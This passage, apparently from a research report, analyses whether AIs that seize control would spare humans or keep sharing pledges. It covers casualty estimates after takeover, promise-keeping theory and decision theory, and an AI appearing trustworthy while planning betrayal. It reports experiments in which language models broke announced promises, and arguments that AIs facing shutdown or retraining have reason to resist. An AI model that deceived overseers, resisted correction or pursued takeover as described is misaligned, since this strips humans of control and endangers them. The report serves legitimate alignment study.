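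Greenblatt adds that failed takeover attempts could kill many people before any AI succeeded. If there were many rogue AIs in different situations, it would be more likely that at least one stood to gain from something like a pandemic.

Greenblatt doesn't think mass killing is always the best strategy for an AI, and he points out that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless. His critics answered that coup leaders want people to rule over, and an AI might not. Greenblatt replied that an AI that gradually builds up power might have no good moment for killing. Early on, an attack would provoke a dangerous response, and later the AI might be so strong that it would gain almost nothing from attacking.

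### One researcher's estimates

Greenblatt has given numerical estimates for these possibilities, all assuming that misaligned AIs have taken over. The estimates are based on his own judgment rather than derived from data.

He starts with the AIs' industrial expansion, which would kill everyone unless the AIs had some motive to prevent those deaths. He thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that they have at least a small motive to keep humans alive. He puts the chance that a small motive isn't enough at about 20%, because the AIs might be impatient, locked in a race, or never get around to acting on it. Human organizations are similarly bad at pursuing small priorities that need few resources but have little to do with their main work. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives 68%, so he puts the chance that a small motive exists and is enough at around 70%.

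He then lowers the 20% to 15%, because he sees perhaps a 30% chance of a large motive, which would probably overcome the obstacles to acting on a small one. He defines a large motive as one worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources. He also adjusts for the possibility that the AIs don't want to expand quickly. After both adjustments, he puts the chance that the expansion kills a high fraction of people at 25%. The table adds the other two causes of death.

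| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die in expectation |
| A wish to kill people or remake them | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die in expectation |

Together these give about a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die on average, which adds roughly another 25 percentage points and brings the expected death toll to about half of all people. The takeover may account for up to 21 of those 50 points, since it kills a quarter of people in the 85% of cases where expansion doesn't cause extinction. Some of those people would have died from the expansion anyway.

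The 85% covers both AIs that care about humans and AIs that would spare people only because an outside party gave them something in return, and Greenblatt doesn't say how much of it comes from each. The reader who suggested the numbers for stars and deaths was far more pessimistic. He put the chance that the AI would have even a small motive of any kind to spare people at no more than 10–15%, and the chance that it would have acquired one in training at only about 1%. He thought developers who managed to make an AI care about humans in the right way would probably also have prevented the takeover.

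If we lower Greenblatt's estimate that the AI would have a small motive to spare humans from 85% to 15% and keep his other assumption, the chance that such a motive exists and is enough falls from about 70% to 12%. Most people would then probably die in the AI's expansion. If we instead assume the motive is certain to exist, the chance rises only to 80%, and the number of deaths from the takeover hardly changes. The dispute over slight caring therefore matters a great deal for what happens after the takeover and much less for whether people survive the takeover itself.

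Greenblatt's estimates also give little reason to expect that humans would get a share of the cosmos. He counts a motive as large if the AI would spend at least a thousandth of its resources on it, and a 1% pledge would require ten times that.

### Concern for humans without a pledge

If an AI that took over leaves humans a share because it cares about them, the sharing pledge is no part of its reason. The pledge doesn't change how much the AI cares about humans or how much it gives up by sharing, so the AI would leave the same share whether the pledge had promised 1% or 10%, or had never been signed.

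The same is true of an AI that is merely reluctant to kill. Even an AI fond enough of humans to leave them a tenth of the universe would do so out of fondness, not to honor the pledge, and it would be a coincidence if the pledge also specified a tenth.

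## Whether a promise could bind an AI that nobody can punish

An AI that leaves humans a share might be keeping an agreement if it promised them one, but not if it acts only out of fondness. Suppose an AI is still weak enough for humans to shut it down, and it promises them a tenth of everything if they let it grow. They agree, and it becomes so powerful that nobody can force it to keep its promise. This is the most favorable case for agreements, because the AI at least gave its word. Philosophers debated the human version of this case centuries ago.

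### Hobbes's Foole and Hume's weak creatures

In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes describes a "Foole" who thinks it is sometimes reasonable to break a covenant, or binding agreement. The Foole is especially interested in breaches that gain someone enough to ignore "the power of other men", as when a usurper wins a kingdom.

Hobbes's argument for keeping agreements covers only those that some power can enforce, or in which one side has already done its part. The young AI's promise is the second kind, since humans would let it grow first and collect their share later. Hobbes argues that without a government to protect them, people can't survive alone and need allies. If a man thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies, they will accept him only by mistake, and he can't sensibly count on that. A rebel who wins a throne has been lucky, and he has also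 taught others to rebel against him.

Hobbes's answer assumes that people are roughly equal in power. After a takeover, the victor needs no allies, and nobody left could follow its example. His point that a promise-breaker can't count on others mistakenly trusting him is stronger before the takeover, when the AI still needs humans to trust it. But an AI that understood people much better than they understood it might reliably predict that they would make this mistake, and then it could reasonably count on their trust.

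In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak in body and mind ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought common humanity would require us to give them "gentle usage", but we would owe them no justice, and they would keep their possessions only as long as we allowed it. Hume believed people should keep their promises because doing so creates trust, which benefits society. He found it unintelligible that, without that benefit, uttering certain sounds should change what another person may do.

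After a takeover, humans would be in the position of the creatures Hume describes. On his view, the AI's promise would stop binding it, and people would depend on its kindness. Kindness might get them a survival share or an Earth share, but it would give them no claim to a tenth of the galaxies. Many philosophers disagree and think promises bind the strong as much as the weak. Even if they are right, an AI that doesn't care about morality would need some other reason to keep its word.

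### Gauthier's answer

The philosopher David Gauthier looked for that reason in self-interest. According to MacIntosh's summary in *Two Gauthiers?*, *Morals by Agreement* (1986) argues that it is rational to become disposed to treat similarly disposed people morally, because people with this disposition do better when they deal with each other, and that once someone has the disposition, it is also rational to act on it. Gauthier calls someone with this disposition a constrained maximizer, and someone who does whatever serves them best at each moment a straightforward maximizer.

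The earlier prisoner's dilemma, with its sentences of one to four years, shows when the constraint benefits a prisoner. Suppose half of all prisoners are constrained maximizers, who stay silent only when they believe their partner is one too.

If constrained maximizers recognize each other 90% of the time, and straightforward maximizers fool them 10% of the time, the constrained serve 2.6 years on average and the straightforward serve 2.9. If recognition falls to 60% and deception rises to 40%, the averages switch, and the straightforward maximizers serve less time. Keeping agreements therefore benefits people only when they are good enough at telling who else will keep them.

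Gauthier's argument applies even when nobody can retaliate. A constrained maximizer would cooperate even in the last round, provided it expected its partner to do the same. But critics, including the philosopher Derek Parfit, doubted that it is rational to act on a disposition just because it was rational to acquire it. Someone might have good reason to take a pill that makes them keep their promises, and equally good reason to take the antidote once they have received what they wanted. A superintelligent AI could probably remove its own disposition to keep promises.

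### Paying the driver

Parfit also invented an example on which the two views of rational choice disagree. In a version with numbers, a man is stranded in the desert without any money. A driver offers to take him to town for $1,000, to be paid when they arrive. She cares only about money, no court would enforce a promise to pay, and she will take him only if she expects him to pay. He values his life at $1 million, and she judges correctly 90% of the time whether someone will pay.

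Suppose the man follows causal decision theory. Once he is in town, paying would cost him $1,000 and can't affect a ride he has already had, so he would keep the money. The driver usually foresees this and leaves him in the desert. He has a 10% chance of a ride, which is worth $100,000 to him.

If the hitchhiker follows logical decision theory, he chooses as if he were settling both what he does in town and what the driver predicts. Paying gives him a 90% chance of a life worth $1 million minus the $1,000 fare, for an expected value of $899,100, so he pays even though he is already safe by then.

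The result changes if the driver can only guess. If she takes half of all hitchhikers regardless of whether they would pay, paying is worth $499,500 and not paying is worth $500,000. Logical decision theory then also recommends keeping the money. But with these amounts, paying is worthwhile if she is right more than about 50.03% of the time, which is only slightly better than chance.

A man who followed causal decision theory could also foresee the problem. While still in the desert, he would want to become someone who pays, if the driver could see the change. So an AI might have reason to become a promise-keeper on either theory, but only if the other party can tell that it has.

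### Programs that read each other

A computer program can read another program's code, so researchers have used programs to study this kind of prediction exactly. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analyzed games in which each player submits a program that can read the opponent's program before choosing a move. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. In one such equilibrium, both players submit a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else, so one extra space in the text of either program would make both defect.

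Mihaly Barasz, Christiano, Yudkowsky and others designed a more flexible program called FairBot in 2014. It searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects.

When two FairBots meet, each one's choice seems to depend on the other's. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, solves this problem. Under the theorem, if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, it can also prove P.

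If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates and would therefore cooperate, making the statement true. The system can prove this implication from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both FairBots cooperate. Each FairBot finds the proof if it searches for long enough, and cooperates. The web supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* notes that this works even if the two programs are in different programming languages.

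FairBot defects against a program that always defects. Its search for a proof fails because no sound system can prove that such a program cooperates. In the prison example, FairBot serves three years instead of the four it would have served by cooperating.

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though FairBot could safely exploit it. PrudentBot, a program from the same research, cooperates with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect real AIs to run on proofs, and treat proof as a simple stand-in for very good reasoning about another mind.

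### Why humans can't play FairBot

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a lab that has built an AI and knows that a reckless rival is two months from building another. The rival's AI would kill everyone and destroy the lab's AI. Both the lab and its AI would gain if the lab released the AI now in return for a share of the future. The AI might be able to commit itself to the deal.

The problem is legibility, or how well one party can tell from another's mind or code whether it will keep a promise. The lab has to predict how the AI will choose once it is superintelligent, but it can't tell an AI that will keep its word from one that is lying or one that is sincere but wrong about its future self. The lab could ask the AI for tools to inspect the AI's mind, but those might be faulty or fake.

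Soares gives an example of how the deal fails. A lab thinks there is a 50% chance that its AI will hand over half the universe as promised. That is worth a quarter of the universe in expectation, far more than the lab expects from its rival's AI, so it releases its own. But the lab would have been just as willing to release an AI that planned to betray it, and that AI would keep the whole universe instead of half.

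We can calculate how well the lab would have to predict whether the AI will keep its promise. Suppose the AI has linear values and promises humans a fraction s of everything. The lab would release it with probability k if it were going to keep its promise, and b if it were going to break it. Keeping the promise is better for the AI only if k(1 − s) > b.

For a promise of half the universe, the lab must be less than half as likely to release a promise-breaker as a promise-keeper. For a promise of a tenth, it must be less than 90% as likely. If the AI promises only an Earth share, which takes perhaps a billionth of its resources, almost any difference in the promise-keeper's favor is enough. A lab that is poor at predicting whether an AI will keep its promise might therefore still secure a small share, even if it could not secure a cosmic one.

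Soares doubts that even this would work. He considers a promise of one star system, about 10^-24 of everything in reach by his estimate. The AI would break the promise only if it were almost certain that the lab's decision hadn't depended on whether it would keep the promise. That takes as much evidence as correctly guessing about 80 coin tosses in a row, and Soares thinks a superintelligence could get that evidence by studying how the humans decided. For example, it might see that they had inspected the wrong part of its mind.

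Humans might be somewhat better than chance at telling good AIs from bad ones in general. Soares replies that this doesn't help, because a particular AI gains nothing by keeping its promise unless the lab would have refused to release that same AI if it were going to break the promise.

The AI has a reason to make its mind readable, since this could get it released, but it would gain more by only appearing readable and then keeping everything. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the lab to someone buying a used car for $8,000. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing, so the purchase makes sense only if the car has more than an 80% chance of working. If the salesman can tell that the buyer knows nothing about cars, he will bring out a broken one. He might be honest with a mechanic, and an AI might likewise keep its promises to minds that could read it but not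 to humans.

Some AIs might see a stronger connection between their choices and ours than Soares expects. One commenter suggested that agents could reasonably differ on how similar another agent's reasoning must be to their own before they treat their decisions as linked. An AI that saw such links everywhere might think its later choice had affected the lab's decision. But the commenter didn't think humans could use this to make an AI treat them well, because humans couldn't control which way the effect went.

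Soares also thinks that humans who could read an AI well enough to make a deal with it wouldn't need the deal. They could probably use the same understanding to build an AI that gave them what they wanted unconditionally. Or they could keep the first AI switched off unless it designed a successor, in a form they could check, that would give the first AI 0.1% of the universe and humans the rest. If it refused, they could try another AI.

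Even if the AI were perfectly legible, the parties would still have to specify what it owed. A promise to spend half the universe on good things is worth little if the AI's idea of good things differs from ours. If several labs are building similar AIs, a rival AI might also accept worse terms than the first. Soares's argument is strongest against large promises to a lab that is mostly guessing, which is roughly the kind of deal labs could offer today.

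### Wei Dai's challenge

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, responded to Soares by recalling an online discussion from about 15 years earlier. The discussion was about a game in which only the cleverer players could work out which rounds would stay private. Yudkowsky had argued that these players would cooperate even in private rounds, because the less clever players would predict any policy of defecting there and respond to it.

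Dai thought this implied that humans could cooperate with a superintelligence. On this view, if alignment turned out to be impossible, we should "cooperate" by building a misaligned AI, and the AI should "cooperate" by treating us well. Dai had disagreed with Yudkowsky at the time, and he now thought Yudkowsky was partly responsible for the hope Soares was trying to dispel.

Yudkowsky doubted that he had ever called such agents friendly, rather than good at coordinating with each other but not with humans. He said that by "less clever" players he had meant ones who couldn't compute which rounds were private but could otherwise simulate their opponents accurately. He hadn't realized that the discussion was about humans.

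Dai pointed out that his original article had mentioned humans in its first paragraph, and that one of Yudkowsky's old comments discussed how Dai himself was predicting a clever player. But Yudkowsky also warned in that comment that someone who fails to compute correctly what the other agent will do can't benefit, because his action doesn't really depend on the other agent's.

Another participant argued that Dai's conclusion follows only if humans would refuse to build an AI that was going to betray them. At present, humanity seems likely to build one either way. Dai replied that his point was mainly historical, and that Yudkowsky used to be too optimistic about how well people could predict whether an AI would betray them. On that account, the two now agree that humans can't predict AIs' behavior well enough for the deal to work.

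### Whether an AI could be honorable

An AI might keep its promise even when it gains nothing, because it values keeping promises, as many people do. Yudkowsky and Soares find this trait in people puzzling, because it isn't obvious why evolution would make anyone keep a deal after the other side had already done its part.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the usual explanation for human honesty, which is that a reputation for it is valuable over a lifetime of deals. But the benefits come much later, and natural selection could not easily produce people who kept only the promises that would help their reputation. It was easier to produce people with a general dislike of lying and cheating. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI training is unlikely to produce the same dislike, because a capable AI could work out when honesty was useful.

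Yudkowsky and Soares add that human honor is unreliable. Not every culture extends it to strangers, and powerful people have often betrayed backers or treaty partners they no longer needed. They accept that other rulers rewarded even foreign supporters generously.

But AIs, unlike evolved creatures, learn from human writing. Christiano's argument about kindness also applies to promises, since most people think they should keep their word and developers reward models for being honest. The explanation of human honor also gives some reason for hope, because if evolution could produce a general habit of honesty more easily than a calculation about each promise, training might too.

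But a model that learned about honor accurately from human writing would also learn that people often abandon it when they gain power over those they made promises to. Training could also make an AI honest only while dishonesty is risky, because early on an AI nearly always faces some chance that its developers will catch it.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honorable humans. They expect the trait to fail as the AI becomes superintelligent. Even if some preference about promises survived, they think it would be as far from keeping deals as our taste for ice cream is from reproductive fitness. For example, an AI might satisfy a taste for kept promises by making and keeping billions of trivial promises to itself.

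They also suggest treating the mature AI as a different person from the young one. Few adults feel bound by what they promised at the age of four. The young AI might be entirely sincere but unable to bind the AI it will become. *Empty Commitments* (2026), a paper on AI agents that promise things they can't deliver, distinguishes this kind of promise, which is already defective when the agent makes it, from one the agent could have kept but broke.

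The four-year-old comparison is not decisive. Adults feel bound by promises they made at 25, and an AI might care more than people do about staying consistent with its past self. Nobody has yet observed what happens to a trained habit of honesty when a system becomes far more intelligent than its trainers.

If honor did survive, it could support a much larger share than slight kindness could, because the promise would set the amount. But by the same inequality as for kindness, the AI would hand over a promised tenth only if it gave keeping the promise a weight of more than about 9%. For an Earth share, a weight of about a billionth would be enough. If the AI treated promise-keeping as a rule instead of weighing it against other things, as some people treat the rule against killing, it might hand over even a tenth.

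### Do language models keep promises now?

Experiments on current language models can test only whether early AI systems keep their promises when little is at stake. The results vary widely from game to game.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six games with three to five players. The researchers told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced they would do, then asked for its actual choice. Each game was played only once, so breaking a promise brought no later penalty.

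In one game, five diners agree to split the bill equally. Each orders either a cheap dish, which costs $2 and gives $5 of enjoyment, or an expensive dish, which costs $8 and gives $10. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each diner comes out $3 ahead. If one diner promises to order the cheap dish but orders the expensive one, that diner comes out $6.80 ahead, and the others come out $1.80 ahead.

Across all six games, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios on average. Rates ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B, a small open model from Alibaba, to 68.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The rates changed little in larger groups.

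The models seemed to distinguish between breaches that hurt others and breaches that didn't. When a model could gain by breaking a promise without making the group worse off, it did so 72.9% of the time, compared with 38.4% when its gain would come at the group's expense. A judge model rated the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises and found that, for most models, most of it showed little sign that the model had noticed it was breaking a promise.

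These figures probably exaggerate how readily the models would break a serious promise, because the researchers told them their goal was to maximize their payout and chose their announcements for them. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably also break one it made itself, but a model might treat an assigned promise as less binding. Researchers would also need to compare these choices with the ones the models make without an announcement to find out whether the promise made any difference.

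A second experiment let the models write their own announcements. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put groups of five models through ten rounds of the same six games. In each round, every model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and then chose what to do. After seeing the results, the models rated how much they trusted each other, and these ratings carried over to the next round.

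The table shows the games in which each model broke its word least and most often when it played with copies of itself.

| Model | Lowest rate of broken announcements | Highest rate of broken announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0%, in a game where the least effort anyone makes sets the reward | 61.9%, in a game where someone must volunteer |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3%, in the effort game | 96.7%, in the diners' game |
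| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2%, in a game about sharing a fishing lake | 98.6%, in a game about visiting a crowded bar |

In the conditions with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the breaches were already in the models' private plans. Some breaches were harmless. In the diners' game, Llama models usually announced that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left the whole group better off.

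Repeated play made some models more honest without making them more cooperative. When one Claude model played the diners' game with four GPT models, nearly all of them began by promising to order cheaply and then ordering the expensive dish. By the fourth round, they were truthfully announcing that they would order the expensive dish.

Trusting models did badly in mixed groups. When one Llama model played with four Claude models, it tended to order the cheap dish if the others said they would, and the others then ordered the expensive one. The Llama model earned an average of $0.02 a round, compared with $2.62 for each Claude model. A lab that releases an AI because the AI's promise sounds sincere is in much the same position as the Llama model.

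Neither experiment reproduces the young AI's deal, because all the players chose at the same time and no model had to decide whether to repay someone who had already kept their side. These announcements weren't covenants by Hobbes's standard, since neither side had any assurance that the other would perform. When Agents Lie also told models to maximize their outcome, and it warns against using its rates as estimates for deployed systems. The results are evidence against the idea that learning from human text is enough to make a model keep its word in every setting. They are much weaker evidence about whether developers could deliberately train models to be honorable, or whether that honor would survive a takeover.

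### A pledge without the AI's promise

A sharing pledge among humans doesn't include a promise by the AI. Hobbes held that no act can be unjust where there has been no covenant, so on his view an AI that took over without having signed the pledge would do no injustice by ignoring it.

The AI would also lack the hitchhiker's reason to pay. Suppose the driver and her sister agree that every passenger should pay $1,000, and the driver then picks up everyone she meets. A passenger who keeps his money gets the same ride as one who pays, so he has no reason to pay under either causal or logical decision theory. Developers who sign a pledge and then build whatever AI they can are like this driver, because they don't make the AI's existence depend on whether it would honor the pledge.

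Honor would also have to cover promises made by others. Someone who always keeps their own word needn't feel bound by a contract between strangers, and an AI trained only to keep its own promises could likewise break a pledge made by the company that built it. The AI might still honor the pledge if it saw itself as the company's successor, as new governments usually honor their predecessors' treaties.

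## Whether the AI would need a reputation with anyone

New governments have a selfish reason to honor old treaties, because other governments will consider their record when deciding whether to sign new ones. An AI with no sense of honor could have the same reason to treat humans well, if it expected to deal with someone who might find out what it had done. Hobbes warned the Foole that people who break agreements lose the trust of others, but after a takeover this warning would no longer give the AI a reason to keep agreements with humans, so that someone could not be human.

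### When a reputation is worth the price

Concern for its reputation gives the AI enough reason to leave humans a share when p × q × V > c. Here p is the chance that someone the AI would otherwise deal with later discovers that it left humans nothing, and q is the chance that the discoverer takes this as a sign of how the AI would treat them and so refuses to deal. V is the value of the dealings the AI would lose, as a fraction of everything in its reach, and c is the fraction it gives up by leaving the share.

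Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of discovery is 0.1, the chance that the discoverer draws the damaging conclusion is 0.001, and the lost dealings are worth 1% of the AI's resources. The AI would then expect to lose a millionth of its resources. An Earth share probably takes less than a billionth of them, so the expected loss is at least a thousand times as large as it needs to be to justify leaving one. But it is 100,000 times too small to justify a 10% share.

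Even if both probabilities were 1, concern for its reputation could never lead the AI to give up more than the dealings are worth. With the probabilities in the illustration, the AI would leave humans a 10% share only if the dealings were worth a thousand times everything it could otherwise have.

The AI would also only need to appear to have behaved well. If it could kill everyone and show later visitors a convincing false record of humans living happily in retirement, it would keep its reputation without leaving humans anything.

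### Other AIs on Earth

The victor may be a group of AIs that would have to live with each other. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Prefer Law to Values* that people should worry less about what future robots value and more about whether robots and humans share a law that keeps the peace. He compares humans among vastly more capable robots to people choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly want the locals to respect their property. If the robots used the same law with us as among themselves, Hanson thinks, our "retirement income" could buy a comfortable place in their world.

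His argument is stronger if AIs expect to become obsolete themselves. An AI that helps seize human property because humans are no longer useful helps establish a rule that newer AIs could use against it. The other AIs would certainly notice the theft, and each could lose everything it owned if property stopped being safe. If they saw the theft as a threat to themselves, they could have enough reason to respect even a very large human holding.

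However, a law of this kind protects what humans already own, and nobody owns the distant galaxies. A sharing pledge could fill this gap if it were a valid contract under the law that the AIs kept. A distributor's claim on a firm that had signed the Windfall Clause would then be an asset like any other, and AIs that enforced contracts in general would enforce this one too. In that case, the pledge would be part of the reason humans got a share.

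The AIs would also need a reason to stay within a common law, and *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes a way to give them one. Under current law, companies own their AIs and would shut down or retrain a misaligned one. The AI therefore has reason to resist, and each side does best by disabling the other first. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Humans and AIs could then make billions of small trades that benefit both, and an AI that attacked humans would lose all future trades.

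Salib and Goldstein think contracts would protect humans from a takeover only indirectly, through the value of future trade. If the two sides simply promised not to destroy each other, nobody would be left to sue after a breach. They accept that the protection from trade fails once humans have nothing more to offer.

They think that might take a long time. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she saves money by paying an accountant $300, because she can earn $500 in that time. Likewise, an AI short of computer chips might pay humans to look after its servers, even if it could do the work better, because humans don't run on chips. But humans do need energy, so an AI short of energy would do the work itself, take over the world's power supply and, in their words, "let humans starve in the dark". A victor that can turn energy and matter into more chips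 and robots would probably end up short of energy rather than chips.

One of their historical examples, from the historian Pieter Emmer, shows how harm to one group can alarm outsiders. The Portuguese Inquisition took all the assets of the merchants it prosecuted, so foreigners who had lent those merchants money couldn't get it back and became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants at all. But the foreigners had their own money at risk, so they didn't need to sympathize with the victims or judge Portugal's character. AIs might similarly object to the seizure of human property if humans owed them money, but they could settle those debts before the seizure.

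The main objection to relying on law is that AIs could agree on laws that exclude humans. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that two superintelligences could supervise the building of a third that both trusted, and gradually give it power until it could enforce their agreement. The third AI could protect the property of AIs but not of humans. Older AIs might worry that a later rule would exclude them too, but it could guarantee that this wouldn't happen. Humans couldn't join on the same terms, because they couldn't check what the third AI would do.

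AIs that can read each other's minds, as FairBot reads its opponent's code, would also have little need to judge each other by how they treated humans. So the shared law seems safest for humans early on, while AIs can't yet verify each other's intentions and excluding humans from its protection might unsettle everyone. Later, the AIs could exclude humans without that risk.

One commenter on Hanson's post argued that fair markets appeared only when people stopped powerful elites from cheating, and that a single dominant AI would face no such check. An AI or group of AIs that took over would already be in that position. A single AI would have no peers to reassure. A group would have already taken power from the governments that made the law, so the law would have to survive that breach, which is much bigger than an unpaid debt. Coup leaders often leave property law alone, though, because they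 need a working economy, and AIs might do the same while they depended on human-owned farms, mines and factories.

### Aliens it might meet

An AI with no rivals on Earth could still expect to meet some as it expanded, though nobody knows whether any exist. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, thinks the observable universe is large enough that it might contain other civilizations, but that this is far from certain and arguably not likely.

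According to the forum post *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2021 model by Hanson and colleagues explains both why we see no aliens and why humans appeared so early in the history of the universe. The model assumes that some "grabby" civilizations expand and keep the space they reach. New civilizations can arise only where no grabby civilization has arrived yet, so they have to arise early. If the model is right, the grabby civilizations are too far away for us to have noticed them, but an AI expanding from Earth would eventually reach their borders.

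Suppose one such civilization starts a billion light-years away today, and both it and the AI expand at half the speed of light. If we ignore the expansion of space, they would meet halfway in a billion years. An impatient AI would place almost no value on dealings that far in the future, but a patient one might care about them a great deal, since a war along the border could waste many galaxies. The aliens would also want to avoid a war, though, whatever the AI had done to humans.

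The aliens could learn something about Earth before they met the AI. In this example, light that left Earth during the takeover reaches their advancing border a third of a billion years before the AI does. By a rough calculation, a telescope mirror as wide as Earth would then collect about a million photons a year of sunlight reflected from Earth. With enough mirrors, the aliens might see that a living planet had gone dark. They would have to be watching already, because no warning could arrive before the light. But they couldn't tell from this light whether the inhabitants had died or moved into computers, let alone whether anyone had signed an agreement.

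After meeting the AI, other civilizations would have to rely mostly on what it showed them. "What can we say about the cosmic host" suggests that civilizations may meet only at the edges of their territory, and that promises about what happens deep inside it would be hard to verify. Earth would be half a billion light-years behind the AI's border. The post also notes that the long delays over such distances make each exchange close to a one-round game, which leaves little time to build a reputation or to punish anyone who breaks a promise.

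If the aliens could instead read the AI's mind, they would be much more likely to learn what it had done to humans, but the breach should affect their decision less, because they could see directly how the AI was going to treat them. A breach would matter most to aliens who could reconstruct the AI's past but not predict its behavior.

Some aliens might not want to deal with anyone. The same post lists several possibilities, including civilizations that hide because they expect any contact to end in conflict, and others that switch off for billions of years until the universe is cold enough for them to compute more efficiently. The AI would gain little from a good reputation with either kind.

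### Selling records of human minds

As customers, aliens could also affect what happens to humans. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares agreed that an AI might plausibly save people's brain states and sell them to aliens. One reader asked why aliens would be more likely than the AI to want humans in a zoo, then suggested that there may be many kinds of aliens, so some could care about humans even if the average alien didn't.

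Even a small chance of selling the records would give the AI reason to keep them. If there were one chance in a million that someone would trade it a star for the records, it could justify using up to a millionth of a star's output to keep them. That is more than 2,000 times the sunlight that falls on Earth, and storing the records would surely take far less.

But this gives the AI a reason to keep records, and it could kill everyone while making them. The AI would have no reason to run the recorded minds while it waited for a buyer, so people might exist only as stored data for a billion years, or forever if nobody came. If a buyer came, what happened to these people would depend on what the buyer wanted them for. Soares counted the outcomes he thought plausible as death, even though some include an afterlife of this kind. Another participant objected that most people care much more about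 whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls the universe, so even a small chance of being left alive deserved more attention.

So the sale would at best lead to a survival share as uploads, and only for people who would accept being uploaded. Aliens who wanted a living civilization could pay more for one, and the AI might then leave an Earth share. In either case, the aliens would not be paying the AI to enforce a human agreement.

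### A community of powerful minds

Bostrom considers a much larger audience, the "cosmic host", meaning whatever beings have preferences and agreements that dominate at the largest scale of existence. They might be gods, galactic civilizations, superintelligent AIs or people running simulations. He thinks a cosmic host probably exists, because there are so many ways one could. For example, the universe may be infinite, in which case it would contain infinitely many advanced civilizations.

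The host might have norms, much as countries have the Geneva Conventions. Bostrom describes several ways these could develop. Advanced minds might come to want similar things as they matured. They could also work out rules together if they were in contact, or predict each other's choices and adjust their own if they could never meet, though this last kind of exchange raises separate problems. A newcomer could then have a selfish reason to follow the norms, since its interests might depend on whether it had done so. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be better than humans at working out what the norms are, and to follow them to the extent that this serves its interests.

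If the norms forbade a newcomer to destroy or rob its creators, they could protect humans even from an AI that cared nothing about them. Bostrom gives some reason to hope the norms would forbid this. He supposes that a good cosmic citizen would avoid illegitimate means of getting its way, and that the host might care about the path a civilization takes as well as where it ends up.

But Bostrom's paper doesn't set out what the norms require, and he wrote it mainly as advice to humans about what kind of AI to build. Some of it supports the opposite conclusion. He warns that an exclusive concern for humans and other life on Earth may be "objectionable and unwise". He also considers the possibility that failed alignment nearly always produces AIs with the same goal. If the host consisted mostly of such AIs, it might well prefer that we fail at alignment too. Having overthrown their own creators,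 its members would have no obvious reason to punish another AI for doing the same.

*What can we say about the cosmic host* questions whether these would be norms at all. It defines a norm as a standard that several parties expect each other to follow, and calls a rule that one side can impose with almost no effort domination. If advanced civilizations differ greatly in power, the strongest may do as they like. The post does propose a minimal set of norms that cooperative minds might share, under which they would give some weight to every being whose welfare matters and avoid irreversibly destroying anything of value. These norms would count against killing eight billion people, and perhaps against ruining their planet, but they wouldn't obviously entitle those people to two billion galaxies.

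The post also reports early experiments on whether thinking about a cosmic host makes an AI kinder to humans. The author had AI delegates, each assigned a philosophical outlook, revise a list of principles for an AI to follow. Another model combined their amendments into two versions, one assuming a 10% chance that the host existed and the other a 90% chance. The 90% version gave human welfare much less weight. The author then tested models from late 2025 on 30 moral dilemmas. Gemini 3 Pro was the most easily influenced, and chose what the host would supposedly want more often under the 90% version. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly favored humans, and GPT-5.1 mostly tried to reduce suffering.

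These results are weak evidence about a superintelligence, because they come from dilemmas that often set human welfare against larger stakes. Still, they show that an AI could take the idea of a cosmic host seriously and treat humans worse as a result.

### Treaties with the weak

History offers some evidence about whether betraying the weak hurts anyone's reputation with the strong. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It*, cite the treaties that European colonists made with Native American tribes. The Europeans broke some of them once the tribes could no longer resist, and drove people off land the treaties had promised them. They mostly kept others, and some of those tribes still exist.

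The East India Company offered to help Mir Jafar, who commanded Bengal's army, become ruler of Bengal. Before long, the Company effectively ruled the province.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that any damage the Europeans expected to their reputations wasn't enough to stop them. Other countries already regarded them as not fully trustworthy, so they had "no spotless reputation to lose". The European powers also kept making treaties with each other. The French government could reasonably think that Britain's treatment of a distant tribe was little evidence of how it would treat France, which had an army and could retaliate.

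The treaties that Europeans kept don't show that reputation protected the weak either. The colonists may have kept them out of honor, because their own courts required it, or because nobody wanted the land enough to break them. To support the reputation argument, we would need cases in which a government kept its word to a tribe because a rival power was watching.

Other tribes had the most reason to be alarmed by a broken treaty, because they could expect the same treatment. Similarly, aliens weaker than the AI would learn the most from what it did to humans, but they would usually have the least to offer it. Much stronger aliens might be valuable partners, but they could defend themselves and so wouldn't need to worry. In the condition above, q therefore tends to fall as V rises. A good reputation would be most useful with aliens who were about as powerful as the AI now but feared falling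 behind it later.

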